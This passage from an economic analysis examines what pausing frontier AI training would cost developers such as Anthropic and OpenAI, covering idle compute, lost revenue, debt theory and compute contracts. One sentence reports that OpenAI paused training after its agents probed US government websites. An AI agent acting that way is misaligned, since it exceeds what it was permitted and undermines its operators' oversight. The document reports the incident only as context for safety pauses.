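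How much a cap would strand depends on what it limits. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and a lower loss means that it predicts text better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of Anthropic, which he co-founded, but thought that loss had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for good results. If a limit covered only loss, a developer that reached it could keep using its chips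 for reinforcement learning, and its models could keep improving. A cap that also covered reinforcement learning would limit capability more reliably and leave more chips idle.

A pause on releases strands a finished model instead of chips. Some of the lost revenue is only delayed, since the developer will have better models to sell when the pause ends. But the pause might not slow scaling at all, because the developer can use its unreleased model to help build the next one.

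Shutting down services differs from other kinds of pause because it would cut off current revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1.3 billion a week. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from business customers who pay according to use. Most of the money would therefore stop on the day the service did. Many of those customers can also leave with little or no notice, and some would not come back. But a developer can keep its pause commitments without shutting down any services, so anyone who counts the whole value of the AI buildout as the cost of a pause is estimating the cost of a shutdown.

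### Moving chips from training to customers

The cost of the two cheaper pauses in the example depends on how much the idle research chips can earn. MacCarthy and Klaus suggested that developers could use them for inference. Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how many chips that would involve.

Kahn reported from Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus for its stock market listing, that the company spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion and brought in $16.28 billion. Research and development made up 80% of the two costs combined.

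Research's true share of compute spending may be a little lower. In *Anthropic, Amended*, the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) published figures from the amended prospectus which imply that Anthropic spent about $5.6 billion on all compute in the second quarter. If it spent $12.1 billion over the half-year, it would have spent $6.5 billion in the first quarter, and its compute bill would have fallen while its revenue more than doubled. It seems likelier that the $9.7 billion covers all uses, which would leave about $7.3 billion, or 75%, for research.

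If Anthropic had moved all of this compute to inference, it could have served four or five times as many requests, but it could not have found enough customers to use that capacity immediately. Its revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter. At that rate, demand would take about 11 months to quadruple, although new models probably caused some of the growth.

To fill the chips sooner, Anthropic would have to cut its prices. Suppose that each 1% cut raised the number of tokens sold by 2%. Halving the price would then quadruple sales and double revenue. If each 1% cut raised sales by only 1%, the price would have to fall by three-quarters to quadruple sales, and revenue would not change, so the extra chips would earn nothing. If several developers moved their chips at once, the result would probably be closer to the second case, because they would all be selling to the same customers.

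Moving a smaller number of chips looks much easier, at least for a company that is short of them. In the third quarter Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts, about half of its $9.9 billion total. It told investors that this cost significantly more than similar compute under its multi-year contracts. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Anthropic's compute bill rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it attributed mainly to the short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

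A developer in that position could have used some of its research chips to serve customers and let the expensive rentals lapse, as far as their notice periods allowed. Each chip it moved would have saved it more than the chip cost. This is the best evidence that a pause in training might improve a developer's finances for a while. But the opportunity may not last, because Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available. This will lower its costs but increase the share of its bill that it cannot reduce during a pause.

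Some chips are easier to move from training to inference than others. Developers can often use the same types for both, but a large training cluster also has costly networking that lets tens of thousands of chips work on one model. Running a copy of a finished model takes far fewer chips, so much of that networking adds nothing when the cluster serves customers. Reinforcement learning is already closer to inference, because the model spends much of it generating answers for the training process to score.

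A gigawatt of AI computing capacity costs very roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year to use under a long-term contract. In the worst case, all of the chips would sit idle, and six weeks of that would cost about $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion per gigawatt, or about one week of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If half of the chips served customers who paid their full cost, that cost would halve.

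The developer owes the $1.2 billion to $1.7 billion whether or not it pauses, so what it loses by pausing is the work the chips would have done. The bill is a fair measure of that loss only if the work would have been worth about what the company paid for it. Research that led to a very profitable model would be worth far more, and a failed experiment would be worth nothing.

### The delays of 2026

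Anthropic has tried a delay of this length. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers it learns in training). He said no incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would extend the delay if its progress by January was not good enough.

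Much of Anthropic's work continued. Amodei wrote in a footnote that smaller-scale research would go on and would make up "some (but far from all) of the delay" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Customers kept all existing models. But while it delayed a training run, the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers to detect misuse, and limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests.

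Anthropic did not publish a cost for any of this. It may have had few idle chips. One reader of StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some other models and would have spent these weeks on their later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay changed the order of the work more than the amount. Moving staff may have cost more. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was transferring over 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security, after moving dozens in the previous months.

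Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares had started trading on November 19, after an initial offering that raised $81 billion. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that they closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Part of that rise may have come from rumors over the weekend, noted by Nolan, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. But if shareholders had thought that six weeks without pretraining would strand a large part of the company's assets, the shares would probably have fallen.

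The delay also seems to have done little to postpone dangerous capabilities. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reported that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate of only two to three days, though the group thought this slightly too low. Most of the progress could continue because research had not stopped.

Anthropic's other experiment may do more for less money. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Lifland estimated that if it did this throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei recommended that legislation require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would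 delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Gould and Bostock thought these delays too short, and explained that researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

These results come from one model of a very uncertain process, but they suggest that the time a pause gains need not depend on how much hardware it leaves idle. During a waiting period, every chip can keep running, and customers could use the new AI model. The developer loses some research speed, but it would lose about as much if it owned no chips.

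OpenAI's pauses came after incidents. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it was concerned about the July break-in at Hugging Face and about early evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that point, while smaller runs and evaluations continued.

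In late September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. This was the company's second halt in three months, according to Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. OpenAI gave no end date. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again.

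The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI kept ChatGPT and its service for software developers running while it paused frontier model training. It also reported that OpenAI would abandon the training run involved in one incident and start a new one. If that is right, OpenAI chose to give up work it had already paid for, which is hard to reconcile with a strong sunk cost effect. The newspaper added that Anthropic had suspended non-essential training after incidents of its own.

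OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped some of their training despite large compute commitments. Anthropic had committed to hundreds of billions of dollars of compute. But in every case the company kept selling its existing models, and it continued some of its research during at least Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's August hold.

### From six weeks to a year

A short delay in pretraining has almost no immediate effect on revenue. A new model earns money only after the company has trained, tested and released it, so pretraining that starts in January instead of November will not reduce sales until well into 2027. Anthropic also had new products to sell, because it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. A company that paused for a year would lose both advantages.

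How much revenue Anthropic would lose in a pause depends on how fast it would otherwise have grown. Cape Fear Advisors projected that the company's revenue for the four quarters after September 2026 would total $81.7 billion if growth slowed and $193.6 billion if growth continued at the third-quarter rate. If a pause froze revenue at its third-quarter level, the total would be $67.8 billion, about $14 billion less than the slower projection and about $126 billion less than the faster one.

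Under the same projections, a six-week delay would lose Anthropic at most about $31 billion over the year on the faster growth path and roughly $3 billion on the slower one. These upper estimates assume that all of the company's growth comes from new models and that the delay pushes the whole growth path back by six weeks. The actual loss is probably much lower, because customers are still finding new uses for existing models and Anthropic expects to make up some of the lost time. But even $3 billion is more than a gigawatt of idle chips would cost over the same six weeks.

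Most of this forgone growth counts toward *C*, the cost of a pause to a company with no data centers to pay for. A developer that rented its chips by the day would lose the same sales. People who conclude that data centers prevent a fast-growing AI company from pausing may be blaming the data centers for an effect that growth would have by itself.

A long pause might also make existing models less profitable. If only one developer paused, its customers could move to a rival with a better model. If all the leading developers paused, weaker companies would have time to catch up and might start a price war. Kahn noted that Anthropic earned more than two dollars for every dollar it spent on compute, and that it warned investors it might have to cut its prices.

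The progress lost to a delay of any given length is also growing. The evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News. On that estimate, a six-week halt to all such work would lose about as much progress as a 12-week halt would have in 2025.

Committed spending matters more as a pause gets longer, because companies commit to buying compute on the assumption that they will grow. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. It expected to pay $69.8 billion under them in the year after September 2026. If its revenue stopped growing, it would take in $67.8 billion, slightly less than it owed even before paying its staff. Anthropic might be able to cover its bills without training new models if businesses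 adopted the existing ones quickly enough, but its accounts do not separate sales that depend on better models from sales that would have come anyway.

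## How debt changes the choice between pausing and continuing

A company whose bills exceed its income, as Anthropic's would if its revenue stopped growing, has to raise the difference from investors or stop paying someone. Money spent on a data center is equally sunk whether it came from shareholders or lenders, but only borrowed money has to be repaid on schedule during a pause. Shareholders have no right to a payment on any particular date, so a company that pauses can leave them without dividends for years, and they can do little except sell their shares or vote out the board. Lenders are owed fixed sums on fixed dates by contract. If the company misses a payment, they can take it to court and may end up owning it.

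But a debt contract, like Schelling's bet, can be renegotiated. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* (2024) argues that renegotiation can make the contract less binding as a commitment if borrower and lender have the same information, but generally not if one knows more than the other. An AI developer usually knows much more than its lenders about what its next model will be able to do.

The commitment that debt creates is less obvious. In some economic models, debt makes a company expand less, and in others it makes the company take more risks or compete harder.

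### Debt as a restraint on managers

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that managers tend to expand their companies beyond the size that is best for shareholders, because growth brings them power and higher pay. He worried most about free cash flow, the cash left after a company has funded every project worth more than it costs. Managers can promise to pay this cash out as dividends but cut them later. If they instead borrow money and give it to shareholders, they must pay interest or risk bankruptcy, so they have less to spend on growth.

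Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and when consumption then fell, the industry had too much capacity and a lot of cash. The ten largest companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984. They kept exploring, although estimates Jensen cited valued the industry's finds at between less than 60 cents and 90 cents per dollar spent. Takeovers and takeover threats led companies to borrow heavily and pay out cash to shareholders, and the companies then cut back.

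On this theory, debt would make a pause more likely if executives wanted to scale more than their investors did. But Jensen's argument applies only if the company does not keep the money it borrows. AI companies borrow to build, so a loan at first gives their managers more to spend and restrains them only later, when interest takes up revenue that could have paid for the next site. Jensen also expected debt to matter less as a restraint in fast-growing companies with very profitable projects and no free cash flow, because they regularly have to raise money from investors anyway.

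*Debt and Seniority* (Hart and Moore, 1994) models how old loans can stop a manager from raising new ones. The manager wants to build a project whatever its return, but can't pay for it out of current earnings. The old debt is senior, so its holders collect before anyone who lends later. New investors will therefore put in no more than the combined earnings of the existing assets and the project, minus what is owed on the old debt.

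In a made-up example, a company's existing assets will earn 100 and a new project costs 50. With no debt, the company can raise the money even if the project will return only 30, because the existing assets cover the loss. With 90 of senior debt, new investors would offer at most 40, which is what would be left after that debt is repaid, so the manager could not build the project. If the project returned 60 instead, they would offer up to 70 and it would go ahead. With 120 of senior debt, they would offer only 40 even for the better project, so the debt would block a worthwhile investment too.

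Enough old debt could therefore stop a developer's leaders from paying for the next model. It would not single out the most dangerous models, because investors compare a project's return with its cost. Hart and Moore also assumed that nobody can lend against the new project alone, but special-purpose vehicles allow such lending. A separate company that owned only the project returning 60 could borrow the 50 it needed even if its parent owed 120.

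### When the loss falls on lenders

In *Agency costs and the theory of the firm* (1976), Jensen and Meckling explained why nobody would lend $100 million to a business whose owner had put in $10,000. The owner would favor projects with enormous payoffs, even if they were very unlikely to succeed, because lenders would bear most of the loss. Economists call this risk shifting. Jensen and Meckling compared it to playing poker with borrowed money and very little of one's own at stake.

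Debt can turn a decision to pause into a decision to continue. Suppose a developer's assets will be worth 80 if it pauses. If it continues, they will be worth 160 with a probability of 0.4 and 20 otherwise, an average of 76. A developer without debt that cared only about money would pause. If it owes 70 and its shareholders aren't liable for debts its assets can't cover, they would keep 10 if it paused and an average of 36 if it continued. A developer that cared only about its shareholders' returns would then continue.

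| | Pause | Continue and succeed (40%) | Continue and fail (60%) | Continue, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole firm | 80 | 160 | 20 | 76 |
| Lenders | 70 | 70 | 20 | 40 |
| Owners | 10 | 90 | 0 | 36 |

If the firm continues, it loses 4 on average as a whole, but its owners gain 26 because its lenders lose 30. The owners' gain always equals the firm's gain minus the lenders' gain, which here is −4 − (−30) = 26. Debt therefore makes pausing 30 more expensive for the owners. In the earlier inequality, *B* > *C* + *S*, this 30 is the part of *S* that comes from debt.

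A debt much smaller than 70 can have the same effect. If the firm owes *D*, and *D* is between 20 and 80, the owners get 80 − *D* by pausing and an average of 0.4(160 − *D*) by continuing. Continuing is better for them once *D* is above about 26.7, a third of what the firm would be worth if it paused.

The lenders would rather the firm paused, and they could pay for a pause by forgiving part of the debt. If they agreed to accept 42 instead of 70 on condition that the firm paused, the owners would get 38 instead of 36 and the lenders 42 instead of 40. Any repayment between 40 and 44 would leave both sides better off. But the lenders would need to be able to verify that the firm had paused. If they cut the debt to 42 without conditions, the owners would still prefer to continue.

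Such a deal is also hard to reach when many people own the debt. Hart and Moore pointed out that each small bondholder does best by giving up nothing while the others make concessions. They noted that in the US, the Trust Indenture Act of 1939 prevents a majority of a public bond's holders from reducing what the rest are owed.

Jensen and Meckling added that lenders who expect risk shifting will charge for it in advance. In the example, they would lend only 40 in return for the developer's promise to repay 70. If the developer could bind itself to pause in these circumstances, it could borrow 70 on the same promise, and its owners would have 80 in all (70 from the loan and 10 from the firm) instead of 76. A developer could therefore profit from putting a pause condition in its loans, as long as the lenders could enforce it.

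With a debt of 70, the lenders would collect 40 on average if the developer continued, so they prefer a pause only if the paused firm would be worth more than 40. The owners prefer a pause only if the paused firm would be worth more than 106. Between those two values, the lenders would want a pause but the owners would want to continue. Below 40, both would want the developer to continue.

### When debt stops the next investment

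Debt can also make owners too cautious. Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, showed that the owners of an indebted firm may turn down a worthwhile project because the gains would go to lenders, a problem now known as debt overhang. Suppose a firm has assets of 80 and debts of 100, and a project would cost 10 and return 15. If the owners paid for the project, the firm's assets would rise to 95, but all of that would belong to the lenders, and the owners would lose their 10. The owners would gain only if the project returned more than 30, because the first 20 would cover the gap between the firm's assets and its debts, and the next 10 would repay what they put in.

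Myers counted almost all discretionary spending as an investment of this kind, including maintenance, advertising, research and hiring. Training the next model would count, so a developer deep in debt might stop scaling because its owners would not pay for more. But safety research would count too. If it protects the firm's value by making an accident less likely, much of the financial benefit goes to the lenders, so the owners have less reason to fund it.

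Debt overhang discourages safe projects more than gambles. If the same 10 bought a one-in-five chance of 75, the average return would still be 15. Success would raise the assets to 155 and leave the owners with 55 after repaying the debt. A one-in-five chance of 55 is worth 11, so they would invest the 10. A frontier training run that might produce a very profitable model, but probably won't, is closer to this gamble than to the safe project.

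The owners' choice also depends on whose money pays for the gamble. If the 10 came out of the firm's remaining cash, the owners would lose nothing by spending it, since the cash would otherwise go to the lenders. They would favor any gamble with some chance of lifting the assets above 100, even one that lost money on average. Compute under a take-or-pay contract is similar, because the developer owes the money whether or not it uses the compute. Risk shifting is therefore more likely to affect what a struggling developer does with the compute it already has, while debt overhang is more likely to affect whether it buys more.

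Myers found that the problem disappears if the debt falls due before the firm has to decide on the investment. The firm then either repays the lenders or hands them the business, in which case the lenders make the investment themselves if it is worthwhile. He doubted that a loan clause requiring managers to "abstain from suboptimal decisions" could achieve the same thing, because limited liability protects shareholders from having to put in more money and lenders could rarely prove that a project would have been worth its cost.

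Changing the order in which lenders are repaid is another solution, according to Hackbarth and Mauer (2009). In the example, the old lenders could let a new lender provide the 10 and be repaid first. The project would go ahead, and the old lenders would have 85 instead of 80. The same arrangement could fund safety work during a pause.

### Debt and competition

Brander and Lewis (1986), in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, extended the logic of risk shifting to two competing firms. Each firm decides how much to borrow and then how much to produce, before it knows how strong demand will be. If demand is weak, an indebted firm goes bankrupt and its lenders take whatever it has earned. Its owners therefore plan only for strong demand, when each extra unit is worth more. Brander and Lewis compared these owners to a football team that is losing late in the game and takes chances it would normally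 avoid.

The two firms in the earlier capacity example faced a price of 120 minus total output, and each unit cost 30. Suppose now that the 120 is the average of two equally likely values, 135 when demand is strong and 105 when demand is weak. A firm that borrows owes 700, which is more than it can earn when demand is weak.

| Which firms borrow | First firm's output | Second firm's output | First firm's average profit | Second firm's average profit |
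| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 30 | 30 | 900 | 900 |
| First firm only | 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 625 |
| Both | 35 | 35 | 700 | 700 |
| Both, with lenders in control | 25 | 25 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The table shows profits before debt payments. When the first firm borrows, its owners ignore the possibility of weak demand and produce 40, and its rival cuts its output to 25. The first firm's average profit rises to 1,000. Its lenders expect to collect 550 of that, but they would have paid 550 for the debt at the start, so the owners gain the whole increase. The second firm has the same reason to borrow, but if both firms do, each earns 700, less than if neither had.

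If lenders ran the firms, they would plan for weak demand and produce only 25, because they collect the same 700 from a firm whenever demand is strong. Brander and Lewis concluded that the owners in an indebted industry might be better off if lenders controlled every firm, though no firm would gain by handing over control on its own.

If AI developers behaved like these firms, debt would make each of them expand faster, and each would expect its rivals to do the same. But this result holds only when extra output is worth most in good times, and it reverses for spending that is worth most in bad times, as advertising can be. If a developer trained a new model mainly to protect itself against a slump, debt could make it train less. Brander and Lewis also held each firm's capacity fixed and left out loan covenants, which might forbid the expansion that the owners wanted.

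Later models differ on whether debt makes firms compete more or less aggressively. Brander and Lewis (1988), in *Bankruptcy cost and the theory of oligopoly*, added the costs of going bankrupt. If these costs are fixed, firms still produce more as they borrow more, but if they are proportional, output first falls and then rises as debt grows. In *Product Market Competition and Optimal Debt Contracts*, lenders know less than borrowers and design their loans accordingly. The resulting cost of finance outweighs the effect Brander and Lewis found, and debt makes firms compete less aggressively. As examples from this literature, Povel and Raith (2004) cited three models in which debt makes firms more aggressive, two in which it makes them less so and one in which it can do either.

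### How indebted firms have behaved

The best evidence comes from leveraged buyouts, in which investors buy a company mostly with borrowed money that the company must repay. Buyouts show the effect of debt fairly clearly because a supermarket chain, for example, has the same stores the day after a buyout but much more debt.

*Capital Structure and Product-Market Competition* (Chevalier, 1995) suggests that debt from buyouts softened competition among American supermarket chains in the late 1980s. When a chain announced a buyout, the share prices of its local competitors rose, though they should have fallen if debt made chains more aggressive. Chains were also more likely to open or add stores in places where a large share of the existing chains had gone through buyouts.

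*Capital Market Imperfections and Countercyclical Markups* (Chevalier and Scharfstein, 1994) argued that a low price is a kind of investment for a supermarket, because it costs money today but wins shoppers who will keep coming back. A chain that is short of cash, or may not survive to see those shoppers return, has less reason to keep prices low. Chevalier and Scharfstein tested this on two recessions.

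The first downturn hit the oil-producing states when oil prices halved in 1986. Local and regional chains there had few stores elsewhere to bring in cash, while national chains were still earning money in states that were growing. Store prices fell less, or rose more, in cities where the local and regional chains had a larger presence. In the national recession of 1990–91, prices also fell less, or rose more, where more chains had gone through buyouts, especially in cities that the recession hit hard. In cities that were still doing badly afterward, chains with buyout debt cut their prices less than their competitors did.

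Phillips (1995), in *Increased Debt and Industry Product Markets*, examined prices and output in four industries whose firms had sharply increased their debt. In three of them, output was lower when the industry's average debt ratio was higher. In the fourth, where competitors had little debt and newcomers could enter fairly easily, output was higher. *Pricing Strategy and Financial Policy* similarly reports that prices usually rise after a buyout of a major firm but may not if its competitors have little debt, perhaps because they can cut prices to drive the indebted firm out.

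Debt has more often made firms cut back than expand, contrary to Brander and Lewis's first model. But debt may not have caused all of the cutbacks. *Capital Structure And Product Market Rivalry* (1995) found that in highly concentrated industries, firms with unproductive plants were more likely to take on debt, and such firms might have cut output anyway.

AI borrowing also differs from a buyout because it pays for new capacity. A developer or cloud company that borrows to build ends up with more chips as well as more debt. The chips give it a reason to produce more, even if the debt makes it more cautious. The buyout studies measure only the effect of the debt.

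Still, training a model resembles cutting grocery prices, in that the cost comes now and the reward later. The supermarket evidence suggests that a developer short of cash would cut back on training first and try to earn more from its existing customers. Debt might then make it easier to delay a training run, but it would make it harder to hold back a finished model, which could start earning money at once. Debt might not make delaying training easier, though, because indebted AI companies compete with Google and Microsoft, which have large, profitable older businesses, and Phillips found that output rose with debt in the industry where competitors had borrowed little.

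### How close to default, and who decides

A company far from default has little reason to shift risk to its lenders. In the example with assets of 80, the firm could repay a debt of 20 or less even if it continued and failed, so the owners would bear the whole loss and would pause. Anthropic seems closer to this case. Its compute bill for the year after September 2026 is less than a tenth of the valuation it sought in June, so its shareholders have far more to lose than its compute suppliers.

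But much of that value depends on growth. Myers divided a firm's value into the assets it already has and its opportunities to make profitable investments later, and argued that those opportunities support much less debt. If a long pause convinced investors that a developer had stopped growing, the value of its opportunities would shrink while the developer's bills stayed the same. Debt could then matter little during a six-week delay but a lot during a pause of a year or more.

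Debt pushes owners hardest toward continuing if pausing would leave the firm unable to repay. If pausing left the firm in the example with assets of 60 instead of 80, the owners would get nothing from it, so they would continue even if the chance of success were only 1%. The lenders would lose about 40 on average as a result.

A pausing firm can be short of cash without being in this position. In Hart and Moore's model, a firm survives if its current earnings cover the payment now due, or if its current and future earnings together cover everything it owes. In the second case, it can borrow to make the payment. A developer whose old AI models will keep earning revenue for years could refinance this way if lenders believed its forecasts.

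The people deciding may also care about more than the value of their shares. If the owners would lose another 50 in status and future income if the company failed, a 60% risk of failure would lower the value of continuing by 30, leaving it worth 6 to them, compared with 10 for pausing. Fear of default favors a pause here because continuing is the risky choice, but it would favor continuing if the pause threatened the company's survival instead.

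In AI, the company that owes the bonds is often not the one that decides whether to train. A neocloud close to default may badly want to gamble, but it can't order a developer to start a training run. Lenders who took over the neocloud would control its chips and rental contracts, but not the developer's research. They would care mainly about whether the developer kept paying rent, and a take-or-pay contract would require it to pay even during a pause.

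Owners and lenders do not count every kind of harm, either. Suppose a firm would certainly receive 90 if it continued and 80 if it paused, and that continuing would also cause 30 of damage to the public. Pausing would be better for society, because continuing would be worth only 60 after subtracting the damage. But the owners would gain 10 by continuing, and lenders owed 70 would be repaid in full either way, so debt would have no effect on the decision.

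Making the firm pay for the harm it causes would help, but debt can weaken the remedy. Suppose the firm is worth 80 if it pauses and 90 if it continues without a disaster. Continuing carries a 15% chance of a disaster costing 1,000, for which courts would hold the firm liable. The firm could pay only what it had, so if it had no debt, its owners would lose 90 in a disaster. Continuing would be worth 76.5 to them on average, so they would pause and keep the 80. If the firm owed 70, its owners would have only 20 to lose. Continuing would be worth 17 to them on average and pausing only 10, so they would continue. The lenders would prefer the pause, because after a disaster they would have to share what was left with the victims.

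## What the financing contracts require during a pause

Lenders can enforce only the rights in their contracts, whether they want a developer to pause or to continue. Two kinds of term could tie a developer to scaling. One would forbid a pause directly, for instance by requiring the developer to train a new model every year or spend a set sum on training. The other requires payments whether or not the developer pauses, and the developer may struggle to make them if a pause cuts its revenue. A mortgage has the second kind of term. The borrower may quit her job, but she can lose the house if she then misses payments.

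Most of the financing terms that AI companies have disclosed concern payments, and none of those behind the data centers of Anthropic, Meta and CoreWeave seems to forbid a developer to stop training. Such a clause could still exist, because Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements it filed for its stock market listing, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). But US rules allow this only for information that is not material to investors. Anthropic would have trouble justifying hiding a ban on pausing, since the ban would surely matter to investors in a company that had promised to pause if certain dangers appeared.

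### What Anthropic owes for compute

On November 2, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had signed about $895.4 billion of commitments, mostly for compute. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic expected to pay $70.7 billion of this in the year after September 2026, slightly more than its earlier figure of $69.8 billion, and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Almost all of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. After the first year, payments would average about $117 billion a year through 2030. A long pause would therefore be much harder to pay for in 2029 than in 2027, unless revenue had also grown.

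Early press reports gave lower totals. After Anthropic's first public filing in October, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) put the commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion, combining $417 billion of deals that start in 2026 and 2027 with $125 billion to $150 billion of later capacity. Forlini reported $125.2 billion of lease payments separately. Adding the leases gives $667 billion to $692 billion, still $203 billion to $228 billion short of the November 2 figure. In the amended filing, Anthropic described $213.8 billion of its commitments as conditional or open to termination, which is about the size of the gap. The first totals were probably lower because they omitted the leases and the conditional deals, though some of these categories may overlap.

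Anthropic's contracts with the three big cloud companies are among the hardest to escape. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the contracts' minimums, which total $276.2 billion. The table also includes Anthropic's deals with SpaceX, which owns xAI and rents out its data centers. Forlini reported the total for those deals, and Cape Fear Advisors reported the notice terms.

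| Supplier | Amount | Period | If Anthropic wants less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference between its spending and the minimum |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | The same; Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to correct it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel only if Microsoft breaches the contract, or for blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
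| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice, from January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other |

The minimums are set in dollars, with no disclosed split between training and inference, so Anthropic could meet them by serving customers if demand were high enough. If it had bought only $80 billion of services from Amazon by April 2036, it would owe another $30 billion and receive no services in return. A one-year pause might not lead to this payment, because Anthropic might make up the shortfall in later years, depending on whether the contract also sets minimums for shorter periods.

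Anthropic's right to cancel late capacity from Microsoft may prove useful, since some of the capacity Microsoft rents from other companies is late. But Anthropic gains this right only when Microsoft is late, so it can't obtain the right by deciding to pause.

### Which commitments could lapse

The conditional and terminable commitments come to $213.8 billion, almost a quarter of the total, but they would give little relief in the first year of a pause. Cape Fear Advisors found that they account for only about $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion due by September 2027, so about 94% of the first year's bill is firm.

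Many of the conditions also concern the supplier. The neocloud Nscale has promised only its best efforts to obtain financing, and $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to another neocloud, Lambda, ends if Lambda cannot secure the lease on its building. Suppliers like these borrow against their contracts with Anthropic. If a pause made lenders doubt that Anthropic would grow, some suppliers might fail to raise the money, and Anthropic would no longer owe them anything. This would ease Anthropic's finances during the pause, but the capacity would be gone when it wanted to resume.

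Lenders had already become more selective by the autumn. On October 25, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off" companies that rely on AI data centers for their revenue. Musk competes with those companies, but if he was even partly right, some of the $213.8 billion may never come due.

The compute Anthropic gets from SpaceX is its easiest large commitment to drop. Either side could end the original Colossus 1 lease with 90 days' notice, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic now has two agreements with SpaceX, which will together cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the compute is delivered. If Anthropic gave notice on each as soon as it could, the first would end by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May.

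Leaving SpaceX might not reduce the $69.8 billion, however, because Anthropic seems to have counted SpaceX payments only until the date when it could leave. Cape Fear Advisors counted about $45.8 billion of the total as firm long-term commitments. Subtracting this and the $4.3 billion of conditional deals leaves $19.7 billion, enough for little more than six months of SpaceX compute at the full rate. If Anthropic did count this way, it would owe the $69.8 billion even after giving notice, and keeping the compute for the whole year would cost more.

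The 90-day exit moves the risk to SpaceX. An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, about $5.0 billion. If a pause led Anthropic to leave, SpaceX could lose about a third of its sales within a few months, without any breach of contract. SpaceX could also use the exit, for instance if it wanted the chips for xAI's models while Anthropic was paused.

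Anthropic has kept some freedom in the data centers it is setting up for itself through a program called Anthropic Direct. It secures space early but delays ordering chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain." Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimated in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a study for the Brookings Institution, that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI training campus, so a developer that has committed only to the building and its power can still avoid most of the expense. But the $125.2 billion of lease payments that Forlini reported is part of Anthropic Direct, so Anthropic has already made large commitments under the program.

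### Credit from suppliers

Some of Anthropic's suppliers also lend it money, and their terms come closest to a penalty for slowing down.

The chipmaker Broadcom agreed in March 2026 to accept up to $42 billion of notes (written promises to repay a debt) from Anthropic. An Anthropic subsidiary leases computing equipment from Broadcom for a quarterly fee, and Anthropic can issue the notes only to pay this fee in place of cash. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it.

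This arrangement would make a pause easier at first for a company short of cash. Anthropic could keep the equipment without paying cash for it, as long as it still had notes left to issue. But a $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion.

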